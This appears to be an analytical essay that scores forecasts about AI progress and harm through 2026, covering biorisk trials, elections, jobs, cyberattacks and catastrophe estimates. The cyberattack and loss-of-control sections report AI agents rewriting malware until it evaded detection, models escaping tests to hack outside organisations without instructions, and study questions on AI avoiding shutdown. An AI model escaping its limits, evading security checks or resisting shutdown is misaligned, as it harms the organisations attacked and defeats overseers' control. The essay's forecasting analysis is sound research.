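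The predictions of a technical limit failed badly. Zitron placed the peak in 2024, before reasoning models, coding agents and nearly all of the mathematical results. Marcus was more careful. He predicted diminishing returns from making models larger but allowed that other methods might work, and reasoning models did depend on a different kind of training. Still, "hitting a wall" was badly misleading as a forecast of what AI would be able to do by 2026.

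Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that sceptical computer scientists used to say they would worry once AI solved a Millennium problem. He accuses today's sceptics of a "shell game", dismissing each achievement as unimportant as soon as AI manages it. Marcus's bet with Brundage is a good defence against that charge, because he fixed the ten tasks three years before the deadline.

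Sceptics who predicted weak revenue were as wrong as those who predicted a technical limit, but it is still unclear whether AI will be profitable. The Argument cites an Epoch AI analysis of GPT-5, which found that OpenAI earned more from the model than it spent running it. The surplus wasn't enough to cover GPT-5's development costs before its successor replaced it.

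## Forecasts of harm and their outcomes

Forecasters can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about the harm it does, so their warnings about harm need to be scored separately. A warning usually rests on three claims: that AI will pass a test of some dangerous skill, that it will then help people do dangerous things in practice, and that people will be harmed as a result. In 2024 and 2025, forecasters mostly expected AI to pass such tests later than it did. In the one large trial of practical help, AI helped less than they expected. Few of their forecasts of actual harm can be scored.

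### OpenAI's ratings of its own models

Respondents to the AI Digest survey estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of four dangers by the end of 2025. OpenAI rated each danger from low to critical, based on the model without safeguards.

| Danger | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
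| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes, but see below | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | None |

The cybersecurity and autonomy questions resolved within months. According to Binksmith and colleagues, OpenAI rated its Deep Research agent medium on cybersecurity and its o3-mini model medium on autonomy before replacing the rating system in April 2025.

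In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question on biological and related threats as ambiguous, because the new system tracked those threats differently. But the final grade was yes, and Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 had met the old standard. Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*, a copy of the question, was still unresolved in July 2026 and showed a 10% chance.

The forecasts' average score depends on how this question is resolved. If it resolves yes, the three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. If it is excluded as ambiguous, the other two average 0.14, which is respectable.

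Under the old definition, a model could earn a high rating by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, enough help to create a threat. Many respondents argued that a new kind of threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI agrees. But they also doubted that AI would help non-experts much, which Epoch AI considers their main mistake.

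The question was about what OpenAI would report, so respondents had to predict the company's judgement as well as its models' abilities. Some thought OpenAI would avoid high ratings because they attract scrutiny. A cautious company might instead rate a model too high. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that companies often publish little about how they test for biological risk, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a rating is too high or too low. It adds that the tests arguably miss the physical difficulties that make sceptics doubt the danger.

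Outside evidence is better on cybersecurity, so the yes there doesn't depend only on OpenAI's own claims. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that AI models could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks typically requiring more than ten years of experience.

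### The virology forecast

The clearest case of experts underestimating a dangerous AI ability comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting of laboratory experiments, until after 2030. The researchers then had the teams take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the best of them by April 2025, more than five years earlier than most participants expected.

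According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. Both results came within months of the survey, so the experts may have misjudged what AI could already do more than how fast it would improve. When they were surveyed, nobody had published a comparison of AI with teams of virologists, and a biologist who had last tried a chatbot a year earlier would have had a poor idea of what the newest models could do.

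Epoch AI sees the same error in the AI Digest survey and says both groups underestimated "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives its users. That claim is too strong for the virology study, because its test measures only how well a model answers questions. A person in a laboratory still has to ask the right questions, recognise a wrong answer and do the work by hand.

### What novices could do in a laboratory

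*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in for the virus. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

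Five of the 76 people without AI completed the three core tasks, and so did four of the 77 people with it. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians, from which the last column follows:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
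|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest, although they had done worse than AI specialists on the benchmarks in the 2022 tournament. This makes sense if superforecasters generally expect less to happen than specialists do, since they would then underestimate AI's test scores but do well on a question about whether beginners can carry out difficult laboratory work.

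The trial is less conclusive than the table suggests. A 27% success rate in the AI group would have meant about 21 successes, so the forecasts of how many people would succeed were clearly too high. But so few people succeeded in either group that the true ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's could be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that forecasters predicted. When Hong and colleagues combined evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on the core tasks 1.3 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.4. The virologists' median forecasts imply the same ratio of 1.3, although their forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate.

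People with AI also got further before they failed. More of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those who succeeded in growing human cells did so sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Newer evidence suggests that AI helps more with some parts of the work than with others. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biological tasks done at a computer. It also reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus from synthetic DNA. The 2025 trial can't show how beginners would do with those models. When Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters about repeating the trial, the median forecast for success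 with AI was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just overestimated AI, so they may have overcorrected.

### From an ability to an epidemic

Correctly forecasting what AI will be able to do does not settle how much harm it will cause. Williams and colleagues surveyed experts, who put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% for 2028. The experts raised it to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match top virologists, which o3's result showed it already could. If they had known about that result and believed their conditional estimates, they should have given a risk about five times as high.

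The laboratory trial, by contrast, slightly lowered forecasters' estimates of the risk. Of the 65 forecasters who answered Parry and colleagues' second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful.

It would take a very long time to find out which of these forecasts is most accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1.5% chance of an epidemic each year and another gives 0.3%. Each year without an epidemic would multiply the odds in favour of the lower forecast by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01. Starting from even odds, it would take about 57 such years to reach 2 to 1. A single epidemic would multiply the odds in favour of the higher forecast by 5.

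An epidemic might not settle much about AI, either. Parry and colleagues counted accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused, so an outbreak could meet their definition even if AI played no part. And if a terrorist had consulted a chatbot, people would still argue about whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

The known record is still short. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said that AI could change the threat from biological weapons but that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). We would expect this under either the 0.3% or the 1.5% forecast.

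### Elections

Before the 2024 elections, many people warned that AI would flood voters with convincing lies. In January 2024, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years. Marcus had warned about AI-generated misinformation in December 2022. At the end of 2024, he wrote that it had become increasingly widespread, as he had predicted, but that the effects had so far been "less than I feared". He was writing about misinformation in general, not only about elections, and remained quite concerned.

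Studies of the elections mostly support that assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world, collected by Wired. About half weren't meant to deceive, and people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. Neither analysis measured how many votes the content changed.

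People could make fake images and voices with AI, and did, but the expected damage didn't visibly follow. One plausible reason is that lies were already easy to produce. A tool that makes something easier has little effect if difficulty wasn't what held people back, and forecasters who looked only at the quality of the fakes would have missed that.

None of these warnings can be scored properly, because ranking a risk first doesn't give it a probability, and Marcus gave no threshold for the effects he feared. A question such as "Will AI misinformation change the result of a national election?" wouldn't have worked well, because the answer depends on how people would have voted without the misinformation. A better question would have asked what share of the false claims checked by a named group of fact-checkers would involve AI. This would have measured only the supply of misinformation, but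 both sides could have accepted the answer.

The only formal forecast close to this subject was AI Digest's unscored question on persuasion. When OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, it said it would deal with the risk in other ways, including restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying.

### Jobs

Marcus predicted with high confidence that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, and probably less than 5%. He was right, but both thresholds are very high. One of his readers commented that losing even 5% of jobs in a single year would be massive. In April 2025, Eric Schmidt forecast that AI would replace most programmers within a year. Marcus's forecast would have been correct even if that had happened, because the 1.9 million programmers in the United States make up only about 1% of its labour force of roughly 170 million.

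Schmidt's forecast failed, and so did the forecast that Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs. Todd found no large effects on employment by October 2026, which also counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment by then but doesn't rule out serious losses in particular occupations. Marcus thought commercial artists and voice actors had been hit hardest, and there are too few of them for their losses to show up in national totals.

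The deadlines for several of the best-known warnings haven't passed yet. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That period ends in May 2030, so low unemployment in 2026 rules out only the fastest version of his forecast. Because he said "could", he could still claim in 2030 that he wasn't wrong, even if the job losses hadn't happened. Erdil's forecast, a 30% chance of fully automated remote work within ten years, runs until 2035.

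Graders will also have to decide what "replaced" means. A company that fires ten people and buys an AI system has plainly replaced someone. If it instead hires ten fewer graduates than it otherwise would have, the effect on employment is the same, but nobody can identify who would have been hired. Interest rates, earlier overhiring and trade policy also affect hiring. A question about employment among, say, programmers under 25 would at least have a numerical answer, and people could argue separately about how much of the change to attribute to AI.

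### Cyberattacks

Marcus's low-confidence predictions for 2025 included a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group that had used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. AI's role was clearly important, but Marcus hadn't said how large the attack had to be to count. If "low confidence" meant about 30%, his Brier score for this prediction is 0.49 if the campaign counts and 0.09 if it doesn't.

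By the following autumn, the evidence was much stronger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until it escaped detection. The hackers also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In other cases, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records and took data from about 200 customers of a single software company.

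Anyone who predicted a large AI-aided attack by the end of 2026 would therefore be right by almost any definition. Marcus's date was perhaps slightly early, a much smaller error than his confidence label might suggest. Forecasters who expected cyber abilities to grow were also right, at least in direction, about the damage, which followed within about a year and a half of OpenAI's medium rating.

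This probably happened sooner in cybersecurity than in biology because hackers work entirely at a computer, where an AI agent can act on its own, try again within seconds and see at once whether it has succeeded. Someone trying to make a virus has to grow cells for weeks. The gap between passing a test and causing damage is therefore much narrower for hacking, so a single correction for all harm forecasts would be too small for one area or too large for the other.

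Anthropic chose the most notable cases involving its own models, so they show that such attacks happen but not how common they are. They also don't show how much less the hackers would have stolen without AI. Anthropic tries to judge this from the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but it can't observe the same group working without AI.

### Loss of control

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had attacked outsiders without being told to. Anthropic said in July that models it was testing had escaped the test and hacked three organisations (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own*, 2026).

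Hardly anyone had made a dated forecast that these incidents could settle. The closest question in the AI Digest survey was on autonomy, and OpenAI's medium rating resolved it early in 2025. That rating described what a model could do if someone misused it or it escaped supervision, not whether it would escape. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control by the end of 2026, which would be far more severe than any of the 2026 incidents. Planned Obsolescence defines such a loss as AI systems that no person or organisation controls and that could withstand even a highly coordinated effort by the US military to destroy them or regain control.

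The forecasts therefore covered an early sign and a disaster, but nothing in between. A question such as "Will a company report by the end of 2026 that its model broke into an outside organisation's systems without instructions?" would already have resolved as yes, and would have separated forecasters more usefully than Cotra's question can. If a risk sceptic had given 5% and a worried forecaster 40%, for example, the outcome would favour the worried forecaster by 8 to 1. It would support the view that models sometimes escape their limits, but not that an escape will end in catastrophe.

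Graders should be careful about closing such questions early. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had missed in an earlier review, according to KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. A company can overlook a break-in by its own model, so incidents may have occurred in a year when none were reported. A fair rule would specify whether the event or the report has to fall before the deadline and allow perhaps a year for late discoveries.

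### Warnings that lead to prevention

If a forecaster predicts an attack and a government or company responds by preventing it, the forecast turns out wrong even though it may have been accurate when she made it. Forecasts of benchmark scores are less prone to this problem, because few people try to stop AI from doing well on tests.

The experts in Williams and colleagues' study expected safeguards to greatly reduce the risk of an epidemic. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also had to keep their models closed and protect them against attempts to bypass safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A year without an epidemic would then be 99.6% likely, compared with 99.7% at the baseline risk of 0.3%, so an epidemic-free 2028 couldn't show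 whether safeguards had worked or AI had added no danger in the first place.

Anthropic's biological cases show how hard it is to judge forecasts of harm. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company disrupted five attempts to use its models for research that could have aided biological weapons, and banned accounts. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* adds that Anthropic couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate, since work on vaccines can look much the same. It chose to be cautious because missing a real plot could do so much harm. Forecasters could therefore count the five cases as near misses or as false alarms, and the evidence doesn't settle which they were.

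Forecasters can also use prevention to excuse any failed warning. A forecaster could say, for example, that AI didn't sway the elections of 2024 because people had been warned. To get credit for that, she should have named the safeguard in advance and said how much difference it would make. Forecasters can do this by giving two conditional probabilities, one with the safeguard and one without, as Williams and colleagues' experts did. The grader then scores only the one whose condition came true.

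The conditions may be only partly met. AI companies have safeguards, but anyone can download open models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Britain's guidance on screening DNA orders was still voluntary in October 2026, according to EconoTimes. The experts' 0.4% therefore doesn't describe the present situation. Neither does the 1.25%, because there is no evidence that half of non-experts can make influenza virus.

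This problem is easier to avoid when forecasting abilities, because researchers can test a model without its safeguards. Hong and colleagues did so in their laboratory trial, and OpenAI's old ratings described models before safeguards for the same reason. For damage, the nearest substitute is to forecast attempts as well as successes, for example by predicting how many AI-aided attacks companies will report having stopped. That number would still depend on how hard the companies look for attacks and how much they choose to publish.

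## What short-run accuracy says about long-run risk forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 yet, so it is tempting to judge such forecasts by how well the same people have predicted AI so far. The argument for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Worried forecasters predicted recent AI progress better than risk sceptics did.
2. People who predict AI progress well understand AI better.
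3. People who understand AI better make better estimates of the risk of catastrophe.
4. Worried forecasters' estimates of that risk therefore deserve more trust.

Each premise is partly true, but the argument gets weaker at every step.

### Did worried forecasters predict progress better?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The more worried specialists also gave more probability to the actual results on all four AI tests. In 2026, people who had expected fast progress generally did better than the survey panels, and far better than anyone who had predicted a technical limit.

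Someone can be worried about AI risk without expecting especially fast progress. Christiano and Yudkowsky are both worried, yet Yudkowsky gave Olympiad gold at least twice the probability that Christiano did. People who expected fast progress also sometimes overestimated it and sometimes underestimated it. Cotra's benchmark forecasts, for example, were mostly too high for 2025 and too low for 2026. In the AI Digest survey, respondents with short timelines scored about as well as those with longer ones.

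The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment, with 11 participants concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, provides a counterexample. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their forecasts of whether AI would be responsible for solving at least one of several famous mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. AI did it in 2026, so the sceptics had the better forecast, having given the outcome twice the probability.

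A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the participants spent at most ten minutes on that question. A narrower version of the premise still holds. People who expected fast progress have mostly been more accurate than people who expected it to stall, and many of those who expected fast progress are worried.

### Does accuracy show understanding?

A forecaster who always gives high numbers will do well whenever AI improves faster than most people expect, whether or not she understands why. Extending a trend line also takes little understanding, yet individual participants in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat that method across all 38 questions. Since most of the resolved AI questions come from a few unusually fast years, a good record may show only that a forecaster tends to give high numbers.

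Correctly predicting both what AI will do and what it won't is better evidence of understanding than correctly predicting only what it will do. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues correctly predicted that the agents of 2025 would be unreliable, which someone who simply expected progress on everything would have got wrong. Few forecasters have a record detailed enough to check in this way.

### Does understanding progress help with catastrophe?

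The weakest premise is that accuracy in short-run forecasts carries over to estimates of catastrophic risk. Benchmark forecasts test almost none of the judgments those estimates require. A forecaster has to judge whether AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, whether developers will notice and keep control, how governments will respond, and how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone.

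People who agree about the speed of AI progress can still draw opposite conclusions about its danger. In the 2023 experiment, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise their estimates, eight would lower them and four wouldn't change them. Within the concerned group, six would lower their estimates and five would raise them. Some participants thought such growth would mean that people had kept very powerful AI under control, and others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close.

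The best reply is that many risk sceptics rely partly on slow progress. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being. These are the median probabilities:

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
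| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The medians for each period don't add up to the total because they can come from different people. Still, the two groups disagreed much less about whether AI would do great harm than about when. One sceptic said his view of the risk would be "substantially different" for the 22nd century or later. If AI develops decades sooner than the sceptics expected, they should move some of that later risk into this century, which could raise their 7.6% estimate considerably.

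High scores in mathematics count against only part of the sceptics' case for low long-run risk. The sceptics also argued that killing every human is hard, that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong in succession, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples.

### Three hypotheses about AI

A simple calculation can separate what benchmark results imply about the speed of AI progress from what they imply about its danger. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that progress is fast and ends in catastrophe, a 30% chance that it is fast and safe, and a 60% chance that it is slow and safe. She then sees a run of surprisingly good benchmark results, which she thinks had an 80% chance of happening if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow.

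She applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that hypothesis is true, which gives 0.08, 0.24 and 0.12. She then divides each by their sum, 0.44, so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The last column of the table adds a second piece of evidence, which I describe below.

| Hypothesis | At the start | After the benchmark results | After an AI break-in |
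|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and dangerous | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Fast and safe | 30% | 55% | 55% |
| Slow | 60% | 27% | 9% |

The benchmark results cut the probability of "slow" by more than half. "Fast and safe" is still three times as likely as "fast and dangerous", because the results were equally likely under both. But the total probability of danger has risen from 10% to 18%, because both fast hypotheses became more likely. More evidence of fast progress could not raise it above 25%, which is her probability of danger if progress is fast.

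A risk sceptic can accept the same evidence and remain a sceptic. If he starts with 0.1% for "fast and dangerous", 39.9% for "fast and safe" and 60% for "slow", the benchmark results raise his estimate of danger to 0.18%. Both estimates grow by a factor of 1.8, so hers is still a hundred times his.

To change the ratio between the two fast hypotheses, they need evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose an AI model breaks into an outside organisation's systems without being told to, and she thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if AI is fast and dangerous, 30% if it is fast and safe, and 10% if it is slow. Her probability of danger then doubles to 36%. The sceptic may dispute these figures, but they would be arguing about evidence that can help distinguish the two fast hypotheses.

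The example assumes that slow progress is safe. If slow progress were as likely to end in catastrophe as fast progress, evidence about speed wouldn't change the estimate of total risk.

The same reasoning applies to trust in people. Forecasters who predicted fast progress equally well deserve equal credit for it, whether or not they are worried about long-run risk.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

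The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 experiment was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, the institute looked for AI safety researchers and knowledgeable generalists whom it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

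The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and held about 35 moderated video calls in pairs. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, but their estimates had barely moved:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
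| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six attributed the change to the public and political response to AI risk that spring, so the debate probably caused little of it.

Such stubbornness isn't unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Stubbornness may be greater here than in most scientific disputes, because no experiment can test a forecast about the year 2100, while those scholars could often test their disagreement with one.

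### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement. The organisers chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer work. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated what each person's estimate of catastrophe should be if the answer was no. The table gives some of the medians. All the questions have deadlines around 2030.

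| Question | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk estimate: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk estimate: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
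| Developers try to disable an expensive model after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |

The question about copying and shutdown did most to narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides. One such pair, given the aliases Blake and Yael, began 22.7 percentage points apart. A yes would make Yael much more worried and widen the gap to about 30 points, while a no would narrow it to about 19. They thought a no was more likely, so on average they could expect the gap to shrink by only about 5%.

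Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. The sceptics would revise their estimates if superforecasters became worried, but the median sceptic wouldn't if alignment researchers became less worried. Apart from changes of mind, the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power or interfering in an election, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment and war between major powers. In both groups, the median participant wouldn't change her estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year, or if AI wrote journal articles and popular apps by itself.

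Of the questions in the table, only the mathematical one, which required AI to have supplied the key pieces of a solution, has clearly resolved. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem probably settled it in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a second qualifying result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A strict judge might hesitate to count this proof,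 but OpenAI's earlier result makes a positive resolution fairly safe.

This was one of the most impressive AI achievements of the period, but both groups' own forecasts imply that it should hardly change their view of the risk. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The concerned group's median would be slightly lower, perhaps because some of them thought such an AI could help with safety research, though the forecasters worked quickly and didn't explain their answers in detail.

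The answer to the 2023 question about forecasting is close to yes. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But the question specified a 2030 test comparing AI's forecasts with a team's median forecast on 100 questions, and nobody has run that test yet. If AI passes, the concerned group's forecast will be better by a factor of 1.7, which would nearly cancel the sceptics' advantage on mathematics.

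The conditions in the question about disabling a model have been partly met. Autonomous hacking is one of its examples of seeking power, and AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations without instructions. But the developer must also try to disable or destroy the model afterwards, and stopping a test doesn't clearly count. A yes to this question would matter more than the mathematical result, because the concerned group's median would be 30% instead of 18%, and the sceptics' 0.20% instead of 0.12%.

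### The case for and against trusting track records

A track record is one of the few things an outsider can check when judging forecasts of catastrophe. Intelligent people make detailed arguments on both sides, and most readers can't evaluate those arguments. A very bad record is stronger evidence than a good one. Someone who has been wrong about AI in the same direction for years without changing their methods probably has a fault in their reasoning that also affects their long-run forecasts. A good record can come from luck, a year of fast progress or a simple trend line.

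There is also some evidence that expertise helps with long-range forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, who found that experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years on some political questions. But the experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two years or less.

However, forecasters learn from feedback, and nobody has had any feedback on forecasts of human extinction. In one large competition where superforecasters proved their skill, questions were open for an average of 214 days. The year 2100 is more than a hundred times as far away. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can predict rare or unprecedented events. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported no significant correlation between participants'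 short-run accuracy and their views on risk, although a test of that size could easily miss a modest correlation.

Forecasters also choose what they study. Someone who finds the arguments for AI catastrophe convincing is more likely to study AI full time, and then to forecast benchmarks better than a generalist. In that case, the worry came before the expertise, and the resulting accuracy is no evidence that the worry was justified. Studying AI closely can also be what makes people worried. A track record can't distinguish these two cases, but looking at people who changed their minds would help. Lifland, for instance, shortened his timeline after underestimating benchmark scores, which is evidence that he learns from mistakes about the speed of AI progress.

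### Does skill carry over to other kinds of questions?

Much of the debate about AI risk depends on conditional forecasts, such as the chance of catastrophe if evaluators find that a model can avoid shutdown. The 2023 experiment gives reason to doubt that people make these well. One question asked participants to suppose that two AI disasters happened by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe in that case at 37%, above the group's starting estimate. When the participants spent about an hour on the same question, the median fell to 17%, which implies that the disasters would make existential catastrophe slightly less likely than they had first estimated.

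The concerned participants also misjudged how they would react to events. Most expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered their estimates within weeks because politicians had started to take the risk seriously.

A conditional forecast isn't necessarily about cause and effect. If the United States passes strict AI laws, the laws may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that something frightening has happened. A forecaster could reasonably support the laws even though she would be more worried if they passed.

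Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new benchmark to test whether AI forecasters' skill carries over to conditional questions, with results due in a few months. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters.

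For questions about cause and effect, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure how much that decision mattered, which nobody can do in the real world. The game can show how much accuracy forecasters lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones, but not how likely a catastrophe is.

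Skill at ordinary forecasting hasn't carried over well even to short-run questions about AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, though he adds that some experts don't see a general problem. If people who forecast politics and economics well can be so wrong about AI a few months ahead, their reputation is a poor reason to trust their AI forecasts for 2100. This counts against relying on superforecasters' low estimates of risk, but it doesn't show that anyone else's estimates are right.

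The best test yet will come in 2030, when most of the questions from the 2023 experiment and many more from the 2022 tournament resolve. Even then, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges, it will be unclear how much accurate forecasts for 2030 should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

### Whom to trust on what

Readers who must combine conflicting forecasts now could start with these weights. They are rough judgements based on few independent outcomes, and a forecaster's recent record on the same kind of question should override them.

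| Subject | Who should get more weight | How much more |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, one or two years ahead | People with good recent records on AI, over generalists | About 3 to 1 |
| AI companies' revenue | People who extend recent growth, over people who expect it to slow soon | About 2 to 1 |
| Jobs, GDP and everyday use, one or two years ahead | People who expect slow adoption, over company leaders and enthusiasts | About 3 to 1 |
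| Catastrophe | Worried forecasters, over risk sceptics | At most 1.4 to 1 |

The weight for benchmarks is close to 3.4 to 1 in favour of AI specialists, the ratio from the four tests in the 2022 tournament after correcting for how closely related the tests were. Revenue gets a lower weight because rapid growth can end suddenly. Harm needs separate weights for each field. In cybersecurity, damage followed soon after AI gained the relevant skills, so the benchmark weights are a reasonable guide. In laboratory biology, superforecasters came closest to the result of the one large trial, so they deserve at least as much weight as specialists.

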